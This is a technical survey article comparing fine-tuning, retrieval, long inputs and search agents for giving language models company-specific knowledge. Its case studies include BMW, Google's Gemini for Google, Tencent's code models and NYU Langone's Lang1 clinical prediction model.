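One recent comparison seems to contradict BMW's result. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested older models with about 7 billion weights on events in 2024, which came after their training data ended. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Mistral-7B scored 27.6% unmodified, 32.0% after training on the raw articles, 65.4% with retrieval, and 81.3% after training on questions and answers.

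It is hard to tell how much of that last score reflects knowledge of the events, because the training and test questions came from the same articles and the fine-tuned model had practised choosing among four options. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of training can mix knowledge with task-specific patterns. The weak result for raw articles fits the other evidence better, since a single set of articles is far less text than Han's team used.

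Fine-tuning can also help a model use retrieval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which each training question comes with one relevant document and several irrelevant ones. The model learns to quote the relevant document and ignore the rest, which remains useful when the documents change.

### Putting every document in the input

All four models in the BMW study date from 2024, and newer ones accept much longer inputs. The full set of manual sections is 232,000 tokens and would fit into GPT-5.4 mini, which accepts 400,000. The tickets total about 1.36 million tokens, too many even for GPT-5.5, which accepts 1.05 million. A firm with a small collection can therefore skip the search and give the model the whole collection.

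In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared putting whole manuals in the input with retrieval by embeddings. Using the manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm, they put 162 safety questions to GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. The models answered 73.1% correctly with all three manuals in the input and 65.4% with retrieval. The average question cost about 12 cents with the full manuals and half a cent with retrieval, and the answers took about as long to arrive.

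BMW's formula can show whether the extra accuracy is worth the money. If a check costs $0.10, an answer by hand costs $1, and users retry half the time, an acceptable answer costs about $0.34 with retrieval and $0.41 with the full manuals. The full manuals are cheaper if an answer by hand costs more than about $2.30. The cost could easily be higher than that for safety questions, especially since a wrong answer might injure someone.

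Hamilton and colleagues also used a model to judge the answers, and it sometimes marked an answer wrong when the system had correctly said that the manuals did not contain the information. These errors affected every method, but they make the absolute scores less reliable.

Other comparisons differ on whether retrieval or long inputs are more accurate. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which weaker models gained more from retrieval and stronger ones did better with long inputs. Retrieval was more dependable when the right response was to decline to answer. According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), long inputs suit evidence spread evenly over many documents, while retrieval suits evidence found in only a few places.

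### Agents that search for themselves

BMW's software searched once for each question. An agent can read the results, try other search terms and open the documents that look promising. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave models tools to do this on top of Microsoft's existing company search. On 150 questions about long financial filings, GPT-5-mini answered 92% correctly. It scored 94% when the researchers gave it the right pages, so the search caused very few errors.

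The paper compares this with 24% for traditional retrieval, but that comparison overstates the gain. The 24% matches a result in *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026), which used a much older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A fairer comparison comes from a test of finding the right web page for a difficult question. The best embedding model ranked a correct page first 27.8% of the time, and the agent 49.6%. The agent used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on that test, and 7.8 times as many on the financial filings.

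Agents also have trouble with very large collections if they have no index to search. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of system on 500 questions as they increased the number of documents from a fictional company. The first was an agent that could list, search and read files. The second was a keyword system that ranked passages by how often they contained the words in the question, giving more weight to rare words. The third used embeddings. All three used Qwen3.6-27B to write the answers.

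| Documents | Agent reading files | Keyword ranking | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 77.4 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
| 21,614 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 44.2 |
| 511,959 | 30.7 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

*Scores out of 100, combining correctness and completeness.*

The agent led slightly on the smallest collection, where it used 39 times as many tokens per question as keyword ranking. Keyword ranking caught up at around 10 million tokens of documents. On the full collection, the agent reached its limit of 80 model calls on 31% of the questions, but its accuracy also fell on questions where it stayed within the limit. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent works best after a ranked search has narrowed the set of documents, which is how Microsoft's system works. They used a small embedding model, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

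BMW's retrieval used embeddings. Searching for exact keywords might work better for the part numbers in its tickets, but the study did not test this. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 116 questions about long chat histories. Keyword search beat embeddings with every combination of model and agent software when the agent saw the search results directly, but neither method won consistently when the software saved the results to a file for the agent to open.

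The software around the model mattered about as much as the search method. With keyword search, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in the team's own software and 76.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Coding agents work largely without embeddings. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven and found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both search a company's files directly.

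These results weaken the case for building an elaborate embedding system, but they do not restore fine-tuning as the usual way to supply facts. The agents and the long-input systems still get the firm's documents when someone asks a question. With a newer model, though, the firm may not need a specialist to tune the search.

Even recent models can find the right page and still give a wrong answer. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (Lin, Low and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents turn clinical trial plans, with a median length of 122 pages, into structured data. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 usually opened the pages they needed, but the best of the nine models scored only 67.4 out of 100 at extracting the outcomes each trial would measure. The score penalises both omissions and false entries.

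The team then wrote instructions for each task and added a step in which the agent checks its own work. These additions improved the scores of an open-weight model with 27 billion weights by 6 to 59 points on eight measures, and it matched or beat some of the leading commercial models. The model already had access to the documents, so the gain came from customising the procedure around it.

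## Google's Gemini trained further on Google's own code

Google trained its Gemini models further on about a trillion tokens of its own engineering records, compared with about half a million tokens for each of BMW's fine-tuned models. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, called Gemini for Google. In a randomised test, Google's developers kept more of the code that Gemini for Google wrote than of the code that plain Gemini wrote, and they needed fewer rounds to get it. The test is good evidence that changing the weights helped, but the paper does not compare this training with retrieval.

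### Private libraries and build rules

Google's developers work in a single repository with billions of lines of code. Much of this code relies on systems Google built for itself, such as Colossus for storing files and Borg for assigning programs to machines. Google has published papers about several of these systems, so a public model may be able to explain what Borg does. But it was not trained on the internal code that uses Borg or the conventions Google's engineers follow.

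Build rules cause similar trouble. They list the libraries each part of a program needs, and build software uses them to compile the program and link it to those libraries before it can run. A model might write a correct date calculation but import a public library where Google has its own, and the build would fail. Developers who used plain Gemini reported needing many more turns to get internal build rules and imports right.

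An agent could look some of this up, as OpenAI's data agent does. Kini and colleagues consider the results of retrieval "quite mixed" because retrieval depends on how good the search is. They also rejected low-rank adaptation because they think it cannot absorb a trillion tokens of new material. Instead, they trained all of the model's weights.

### Two work records as training examples

Ordinary source code makes up only part of the training set. In the paper's illustrative breakdown, 25% is code for completion exercises, 23% is timelines of engineers' activity, 22% is problems paired with their fixes, 20% is changes to existing code, and 10% is documentation and production logs.

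Many of the changes come from code review. Before new code enters the repository, a colleague reads it and leaves comments. Suppose a reviewer writes, "This looks up the same customer on every pass of the loop. Do it once, before the loop." The author moves one line, and the reviewer approves. The review tool now stores the original code, the comment and the revised code.

To make a training example, software gives the model the old code and the comment as input. The target is the edit, written as a short list of lines to remove and lines to add. If Δ is the edit, training adjusts the weights to raise

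P(Δ | old code, comment)

which is the probability that the model assigns to that edit, given the input. For each token, the training software computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and 50% gives 0.69. The software counts the loss only on the tokens that changed, so the training concentrates on the edit and ignores the code around it.

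Failed builds provide similar training examples. Google's code editor records snapshots as a developer works. In one case from the paper, the build fails at snapshot 2 and succeeds at snapshot 5, so the changes between the two presumably fixed the fault. The input is the broken code and the error message, which takes the place of the reviewer's comment, and the target is the set of changes.

This method gave Google millions of examples without anyone labelling them by hand. Some are probably poor, because a developer can make a build succeed by deleting the part that failed, or may change something unrelated while fixing it.

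Other firms can collect the same kind of record. Jane Street, a trading firm, writes most of its software in OCaml, a language with far less public code than Python or Java. The firm had found that showing its code to an off-the-shelf model was not enough. *Building AI-Powered Developer Tools at Jane Street* (Crepezzi, 2025), by an engineer at the firm, describes how it takes snapshots of developers' workstations every 20 seconds, along with the state of the build. When a build goes from working to broken and back, the firm pairs the error with the edit that fixed it.

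Some of Google's data hurt the model's performance. The team added reconstructed accounts of how a developer might have reached a change, with each search, file and piece of reasoning written out. These were meant to improve the model's reasoning, but they made it worse at calling tools after the later stages of training. Custom data formats also caused problems, and the team had more success with formats Gemini had already seen in its original training.

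After the continued training, Google fine-tuned the model on smaller, hand-checked datasets. Many of these came from logs of its own coding tools, which recorded whether developers had accepted, rejected or rewritten each suggestion.

### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

The team's first attempt made the model good at maintaining Google's existing code but badly damaged its general abilities, leaving it much worse at ordinary programming problems. That attempt started from the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of Gemini's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

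The second attempt started from an earlier checkpoint, before Gemini's pre-training had fully settled. The team also mixed some of Gemini's original training data with Google's records, a method called data replay.

| Version | Data science | Code from plain-language requests | Competitive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Trained further from the final checkpoint | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
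| Branched earlier, with original data mixed in | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

*Percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.*

The usual explanation for this kind of forgetting is that many skills share the same weights, so learning a new task overwrites weights that an earlier task relied on. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) traces this explanation to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Data replay counteracts the forgetting because the loss on the original data rises if the model gets worse at it, and training then pushes the weights back. Branching early probably helps because the model learns Google's material alongside the last part of its general training instead of afterwards.

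The two remedies together recovered about 70% of the points lost in competitive coding, 80% in data science and 89% in writing code from plain-language requests. Google does not report results for either alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Other firms can rarely use both an earlier checkpoint and the original training data, because developers of open-weight models usually publish the final weights without either. They can mix in public text in place of the original data, but they usually have to start from the final weights, as Google did in its failed attempt.

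### Overloaded experts

Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets a model have a very large number of weights without using them all for every token, but it works well only if the router spreads tokens fairly evenly across the experts.

If a batch has T tokens and each goes to K of the E experts, an equal share for one expert is

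r = TK / E

With 1,000 tokens, 64 experts and eight experts per token, r is 125. Many systems also cap the number of tokens each expert can take. If the router sends 400 tokens to an expert with room for 150, the other 250 skip it, and the model learns less from them.

Google's internal code is much more uniform than general text, so the router kept sending tokens to the same experts and the system dropped many of them. The scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through the run. The team changed the routing method to fix this, but the paper does not explain how.

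Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, studied the same problem in the open model OLMoE. They measure each expert's error as

e = (r − L) / r

where L is the number of tokens the expert received. In the example above, an expert with 50 tokens has an error of 0.6, and one with 400 has an error of −2.2. After each training step, their method adds a small multiple of the error to a running correction, which it then adds to the expert's score when the router chooses. A neglected expert's score therefore keeps rising until the router uses it again. When they trained OLMoE further on a new body of text, this kept the load more even than two standard methods did, and the model predicted text about equally well. OLMoE is a small model, so the method may need changes at Gemini's scale.

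### The randomised test

In September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 developers to either Gemini for Google or plain Gemini, without telling them which one they had. Most used the model as an agent inside their code editor, where it could plan a task, edit several files and correct itself when tests failed. The analysis covers seven full working days. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 97% of use, and Flash, a faster model, accounted for the rest.

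| Measure | What it counts | Change with Gemini for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations per turn | Rounds needed to satisfy a request | −23.1% |
| Turn duration | Average time from request to finished response | −8.9% |
| Block acceptance | Share of the model's continuous blocks of code that developers accepted | +4.5% |
| Line acceptance | Share of the model's lines that developers accepted | +4.5% |
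| Submitted changes | Code changes submitted with the agent's help | +11% to 14% |
| Code survival | Share of accepted code still present in the final submission | +16.8% |

The changes are relative. If developers with plain Gemini kept 50% of the code they had accepted, for example, a 16.8% rise would mean the other group kept 58.4%. Kini and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant, but do not give the underlying rates or margins of error.

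Survival is probably the most informative measure, because it counts only the code that remains after developers edit it. A developer may accept a block because it looks about right, then rewrite half of it to use the correct library, and the whole block would still count as accepted. The rise in submitted changes is harder to interpret, because developers may have used the agent for changes they would otherwise have written by hand.

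"Iterations per turn" is also a little ambiguous. The paper takes the fall to mean that developers needed fewer exchanges to get what they wanted, but it could also mean that the agent took fewer steps within each request. The requests took less time under either reading.

Some developers given plain Gemini complained that the quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get Gemini for Google back. These complaints support the measured results, but they also show that part of the control group had lost a tool it was used to. Those developers may have been writing prompts that suited the customised model, which would have made plain Gemini look somewhat worse than it would to a new user.

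### Smaller gains on fixed tests

The advantage was much smaller on Google's internal offline tests, where models work through a fixed set of tasks. Gemini for Google scored 5% higher than plain Gemini 2.5 Pro on typical engineering tasks and 4% higher on code transformations.

It also scored 5% higher on SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source programs. Knowing Google's private libraries doesn't help with open-source code, so some of the gain must have come from general skill at changing existing code, which the review comments and build fixes would also teach.

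Results on other public tests varied. On Aider, a test of code editing, the customised model did 13% better when it had to write its edits as blocks to find and replace, but 6% worse in a format that requires exact markers on every line. Outside coding, it did 4% better on the abstract puzzles of ARC AGI and 3% better on graduate-level reasoning, but 6% worse on a set of mathematics olympiad problems and 16% worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. The paper concludes that the training preserved the model's fundamental intelligence, which is generous given the drop on Humanity's Last Exam.

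The gains were larger in daily use, possibly because a fixed test may record only whether the model eventually succeeded. If plain Gemini imports the wrong library, reads the error and corrects itself, it can still pass, but a developer has to wait through the extra rounds. Fine-tuning on logs may also have taught the model which suggestions Google's developers tend to accept. Google compared only the fully customised version with plain Gemini, so it is hard to separate the effect of the trillion tokens from that of the much smaller set of logs.

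The paper also describes large projects that used the customised model. In one, the model helped convert 5,359 old test files to a newer framework in three months, and developers committed about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged. But these projects had no comparison group using plain Gemini, so they provide little evidence of the value of the extra training.

### Retrieval and newer models

Kini and colleagues left a comparison with retrieval out of the paper "for brevity's sake". Plain Gemini could react to errors and test results during the experiment, which gave it some information about Google's code. But a search system designed around Google's libraries and build rules might have closed part of the gap at a lower cost.

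One advantage of training is speed. Smart Paste, a feature in Google's editor, adjusts pasted code to fit its new location, for example by changing variable names and imports. It has to respond within milliseconds, which leaves little time to search and read other files. Developers accept about 45% of its suggestions.

The comparison is also dated, because Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 3. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro because it had the most complete internal test results for that version. A newer general model might do as well as the customised older one, especially where the gain came from general coding skill. Google can train each new Gemini on its records too, but it has to repeat the work each time.

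Google is now relying more on models trained on its internal code, according to The Decoder's *google builds elite team to close the coding gap with anthropic*, which cites The Information. Google does not plan to release such models because they contain trade secrets, according to heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*.

In September 2026, however, Google gave more of its engineers access to Claude Opus 5, a general model from its rival Anthropic. Quotas limit its use, and Gemini remains the main model, according to *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026). The Taiwanese news report *Google 開放工程師使用 Claude AI 模型整合趨勢挑戰內部自研* (商傳媒, 2026) states that Google had previously allowed such tools only for its DeepMind laboratory and some high-priority projects. It links the change to some engineers' dissatisfaction with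 Gemini's coding, and adds that Google has invested up to $40 billion in Anthropic.

Claude has presumably not been trained on Google's private code, so some engineers must expect a strong general model to be worth using without that training. But neither article compares Claude with Gemini for Google on the same tasks, and Google offers Claude for specialised uses, not as a replacement.

### Firms that start from someone else's model

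Most organisations do not have their own large model like Gemini to train. The closest evidence for them comes from the Chinese company Tencent, whose WeChat division has a large private codebase and will not send it to commercial coding services. In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained six open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 120,000 of the division's files, about 401 million tokens. They also built a retrieval system from the same files to compare with training, a comparison missing from Google's paper.

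In the test, each model was given 20 lines of code and had to predict the next one exactly. On average, the unmodified models got 24.8% of the lines right. Training raised this to 44.2%, and retrieval with a keyword search raised it to 53.8%. Using both gave 57.4%, so training added only a little once retrieval was in place.

Retrieval also improved more with additional code. When the team increased the collection from 90,000 to 120,000 files, the scores of three trained models rose by an average of 0.35 points, compared with 2.26 points for keyword retrieval. But the task may favour retrieval, because large codebases contain many similar passages and a search can often find a near-copy of the missing line. Predicting one line is also much simpler than the work of Google's agent.

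Tencent's models also lost some of their earlier programming ability. Their average score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 44.7% to 34.0%. On another set of basic problems, the largest Qwen model's score fell from 70.4% to 36.1%. The training used Tencent's code with no general data mixed in, so the results resemble those of Google's first attempt.

But retrieval made the models slower. Adding five retrieved passages increased the average input from 246 tokens to about 2,500, and processing speed fell from 4,031 tokens per second to 874. For code completion, where a developer is waiting in the middle of a line, the trained model's speed could justify its lower accuracy.

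Continued training can also work on a much larger model made by another organisation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a coding tool, started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first trained it further on a large, mostly code-based dataset, and the model's loss on Cursor's own codebase fell steadily. Cursor then trained it on realistic coding tasks, rewarding good solutions.

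Cursor also tested whether continued training made the later practice more effective. It gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued training, then identical practice. The copies with lower loss on code then earned higher rewards. But Cursor sells one model to all its customers, so this is evidence for specialising in programming and only weak evidence for specialising in one company's code.

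*Software Engineering LLMs* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large technology company that pre-trained its own 92-billion-weight coding model for more than 100,000 developers. The team added 4,572 worked examples of refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. The model's score rose by 18 percentage points on a refactoring test and by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified.

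Nearly all the examples came from tasks that involved renaming something consistently across a program, which is useful in any codebase. Newer general models may make this kind of training unnecessary. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that the leading models now solve more than 96% of SWE-bench Verified. General models may take longer to make the training unnecessary for refactoring, since GPT-5.2 solved only 62% of the tasks in the refactoring test and failed every one that required splitting a class in two.

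### What the training costs

Google does not report the cost of training Gemini for Google, but a rough estimate is possible for an open-weight model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about

6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For a model like Kimi K2.5 and a trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 1 trillion, or about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. If one graphics processor (GPU) performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the run takes about 133,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is about $400,000.

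The true cost would be higher. Real runs are often less efficient, and some fail, as Google's first attempt did. Google also ran many experiments on smaller models to find the best mix of data. Staff have to write the software that turns code reviews and builds into training examples, and check the data for fine-tuning.

Tencent's training was far cheaper because its models and dataset were much smaller. Training runs took between 3.5 and 41.4 hours on a server with eight GPUs, so the longest used about 331 GPU-hours and would cost roughly $1,000 at the same price. Preparing the keyword index took two minutes.

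Most organisations are limited more by how much data they have than by the price of computing. Tencent's 120,000 files amounted to 1/2,500 of Google's trillion tokens, and BMW's quality tickets to less than 1/700,000. Even a company with plenty of code cannot retrain its model whenever its software changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that full post-training runs of the 92-billion-weight model follow a fixed schedule because they need so much computing power. Between runs, the team tests new training data by fine-tuning an existing version of the model.

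## NYU Langone's model trained on its own patient records

Google and Tencent started from existing models, but NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, trained its own from scratch. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Their training text combined 80 billion tokens from the group's patient records with 627 billion from the internet. After fine-tuning on past cases, the 1-billion-weight Lang1 predicted events such as readmissions better than much larger general models. But those general models are now old, and most of the benefit seems to have come from the fine-tuning, which can also be done with a general model.

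### Five predictions from a patient's notes

The records run from 2003 to 2023 and contain about 180 million notes on 11.7 million patients. The team first trained Lang1 to predict the next token in this text, as is standard for language models, and then fine-tuned it on notes paired with what later happened to the patient.

Two of the five tasks are to predict whether a patient will return within 30 days of leaving hospital, and whether a newly admitted patient will die during the stay. The third is to predict which of four ranges the length of the stay will fall into, which helps the hospital plan beds and staff. The fourth is to predict whether the insurer will initially refuse the claim, even if it later pays on appeal, so that the hospital can fix gaps in its paperwork before submitting it. The last is to estimate the Charlson comorbidity index, a score for chronic illness that a hospital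 can't calculate when a patient's history is missing.

Each task is a multiple-choice question. For readmission, the model receives the discharge note and the question, with "no" as option A and "yes" as option B. The probability it gives to B is its estimate of the risk. Lang1 learned this task from 362,259 notes written between 2013 and May 2021, and the main test used 97,586 notes from 2024. Testing on later notes is realistic because a hospital always uses a model on patients who come after the ones it learned from. Lang1's accuracy on readmissions fell as the test notes became more recent.

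### AUROC

About 11% of the patients in the readmission data came back within 30 days, so a model that always answered "no" would be about 89% accurate without identifying any of them. Jiang and colleagues report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. The curve plots the share of readmitted patients that a model flags against the share of other patients it flags by mistake, at every possible cut-off.

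The area under the curve has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to a randomly chosen patient who was not. Ties count as half, so

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a model gives two readmitted patients risks of 80% and 40%, and three patients who were not readmitted risks of 60%, 30% and 10%. Pairing each readmitted patient with each of the others makes six pairs. The model gives the readmitted patient the higher risk in every pair except 40% against 60%, so its AUROC is five out of six, or about 83%. Random guessing would average 50%.

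AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If the model halved every risk, its AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor relying on the predictions would underestimate the danger. Hospitals therefore also need to check calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted readmission risk of 30% will be readmitted. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) recommends this check for models that simulate a patient's future from medical records. Lang1's predictions were well calibrated on all five tasks.

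### How much the hospital's notes added

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the paper in March 2026, under the same title. It gives these results:

| Model | Weights | Fine-tuned on NYU cases | Average AUROC | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | Yes | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Yes, with low-rank adaptation | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
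| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | No | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

Without fine-tuning, even the best general model, DeepSeek R1, did poorly on every task except predicting deaths. The team suspects that deaths are easier because published case reports describe similar patients. Lang1 did no better before fine-tuning, and stayed close to chance however many patient notes it was trained on. One likely reason is that whoever writes a discharge note doesn't yet know whether the patient will come back, so the note seldom includes that outcome.

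The ranges in the two versions differ partly because the 2025 paper covers several untuned models, which scored 36.6% to 71.7% on the four harder tasks, while the 2026 version gives 60.4% to 71.1% for DeepSeek R1 alone. In the 2025 paper, Lang1's lead over the best untuned model ranged from 1.66 points for deaths to 23.66 for denied claims. An earlier talk by Jiang (2025) had put the lead at 1.6 to 27.0 points. The 2026 version emphasises averages, with Lang1 12.7 points ahead of DeepSeek R1.

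In the 2025 paper, Lang1 outscored fine-tuned general models by 3.64 to 6.75 points. The 2026 averages put it 4.7 points ahead of the 70-billion-weight model and 12.8 ahead of the small Llama, but the second figure is probably misleading. The Llama's 72.4% is close to its score in the 2025 paper after training on all five tasks together, a method that worked poorly for it. When the team trained a separate copy for each task, Llama averaged about 82.6% and Lang1 about 85.4%. The two models were the same size and were fine-tuned on the same past cases, so Lang1's different first stage of training added about three points.

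The small Llama also scored higher than the model 70 times its size, 82.6% to 80.5%. The team trained every weight of the small model but only a low-rank addition to the large one, with a rank of 8 (BMW used 64), so the large model might have done better with fuller training.

The untuned models were also at some disadvantage in the test. The team could not see GPT-4o's probabilities, so for most tasks they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. A patient with a 1% risk and one with a 4% risk would both usually get ten answers of "no", and the tie would earn only half a point. DeepSeek R1 is designed to reason at length before it answers, but the team read its probabilities for the answer letters, so it presumably answered without that reasoning.

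The newest general model named in either version is DeepSeek R1, from January 2025. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Llama 2 from 2023. General models have improved a great deal since then. In finance, they overtook BloombergGPT, a model trained on financial text.

Lang1 improved only slightly on NYUTron, the group's 2023 model, which had 109 million weights and needed a separate copy for each task. Lang1's practical advantage is that one copy can handle all five tasks with almost no loss in performance. Training the 1-billion-weight version took about 30 days on 64 GPUs and would cost about $180,000 at cloud prices, not counting the cost of staff or collecting the records.

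### The test in Boston

Lang1's advantage could come from hospital notes in general or from NYU Langone's notes in particular. If hospital notes in general are enough, one supplier could train a model and sell it to every hospital. Otherwise each hospital would need its own.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on records of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel, a hospital in Boston. They fine-tuned Lang1 and the small Llama on past cases from either New York or Boston, then tested both models on Boston patients.

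| Model | Source of past cases | Readmission | Death in hospital | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | New York | 66.4 | 83.7 | 65.2 |
| Lang1 | Boston | 67.7 | 85.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | New York | 60.8 | 83.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | Boston | 58.3 | 77.3 | 55.2 |

*AUROC in per cent on Boston patients. The margins of error are about 1.5 points for readmission, 3 for deaths and 2 for length of stay.*

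Lang1 did about as well with New York's cases as with Boston's. When both models learned from Boston's cases, Lang1 scored 8 to 10 points higher than the other model on each task, even though the notes it had been trained on came from another city. Most of what it learned from those notes therefore seems to apply to other hospitals.

The kind of medical text a model trains on matters too. Jiang and colleagues compared Lang1 with a version of Llama further trained on published biomedical text. With only 100 past cases to learn from, Lang1 scored 17.9 points higher at predicting readmissions in New York. This suggests a hospital with few cases of its own could gain a lot from a model trained on another hospital's notes.

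Each local case was still worth more for training than a case from elsewhere, though a very large outside set made up for the difference. In predicting deaths, Lang1 did at least as well when trained on about 4,500 local notes from Boston as on more than 330,000 from New York.

The Boston test also left out insurance denials, where Lang1 had its largest lead over the untuned models. Insurers' rules and a hospital's billing habits probably vary more from place to place than the signs that a patient is dying. A model that has learned which claims New York insurers refuse may be much less useful in Boston.

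According to NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System*, NYUTron was less accurate when the team moved it between the group's hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn, because the patients were different. Fine-tuning on local cases restored the lost accuracy.

A model trained in one country can also work in another. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* (2026) used a model trained on American records to predict how long patients would stay in an Italian hospital. The model explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay, compared with 68.5% for a simpler method that counted the codes in each patient's record. The simpler method did better in some departments, including oncology and rehabilitation. The American model also relied on the Italian hospital storing its data in a standard form, which not every hospital does.

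### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic's sepsis model is an older example of what can go wrong when many hospitals use one prediction product. Epic is the largest supplier of patient-record software to American hospitals, and its model warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

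In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospitals. They measured an AUROC of 63%, while Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83% (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

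Some of the gap came from a disagreement about what the model should predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A hospital that trained its own model on billing codes could have had the same problem. The researchers also left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, since those were too late to help.

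The Epic case is therefore better evidence for local testing than for local training. Each hospital needs to decide what counts as sepsis and when a warning is early enough, then measure the product on its own patients. Together with the Boston results, the case suggests that hospitals could share a model trained on hospital notes, test it locally, and fine-tune it where the tests show a weakness. This would take each hospital far less work than training a model from scratch.

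### General models on medical questions

General models do much better at answering medical questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products made for doctors. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone is a senior researcher on both this study and Lang1, so the same group found general models better at answering medical questions and worse at predicting what would happen to its patients. The two findings are compatible because, unlike medical knowledge, NYU Langone's patient outcomes aren't widely published.

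The published version, from June 2026, used newer general models and added 100 questions based on physicians' real queries. Doctors graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and again preferred the general models. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) that both suppliers objected. OpenEvidence argued that the benchmark answers were in the general models' training data, and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had made the required disclosures. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence did better, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

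Smaller models show a similar pattern. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It answered 59.7% correctly, and a version fine-tuned on medical text answered 57.2%. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026) found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, and suggests catastrophic forgetting as one possible cause. It warns that the models also differed in age and size, so the result does not show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

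However, exam questions are a poor guide to hospital work. Leading models score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on a set of tasks built from real clinical text was 44.8%, according to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026).

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to Lang1. It tested newer general models on predictions from patients' notes. In predicting deaths in hospital from the first 24 hours of notes, DeepSeek R1 reached an AUROC of 90.8% and GPT-5 reached 89.8%, both without fine-tuning. The best of the older medical models reached 88.0% after fine-tuning. For readmission within 30 days, GPT-5 reached 86.3% and OpenAI's o3-mini 87.6%, both well ahead of the older medical models.

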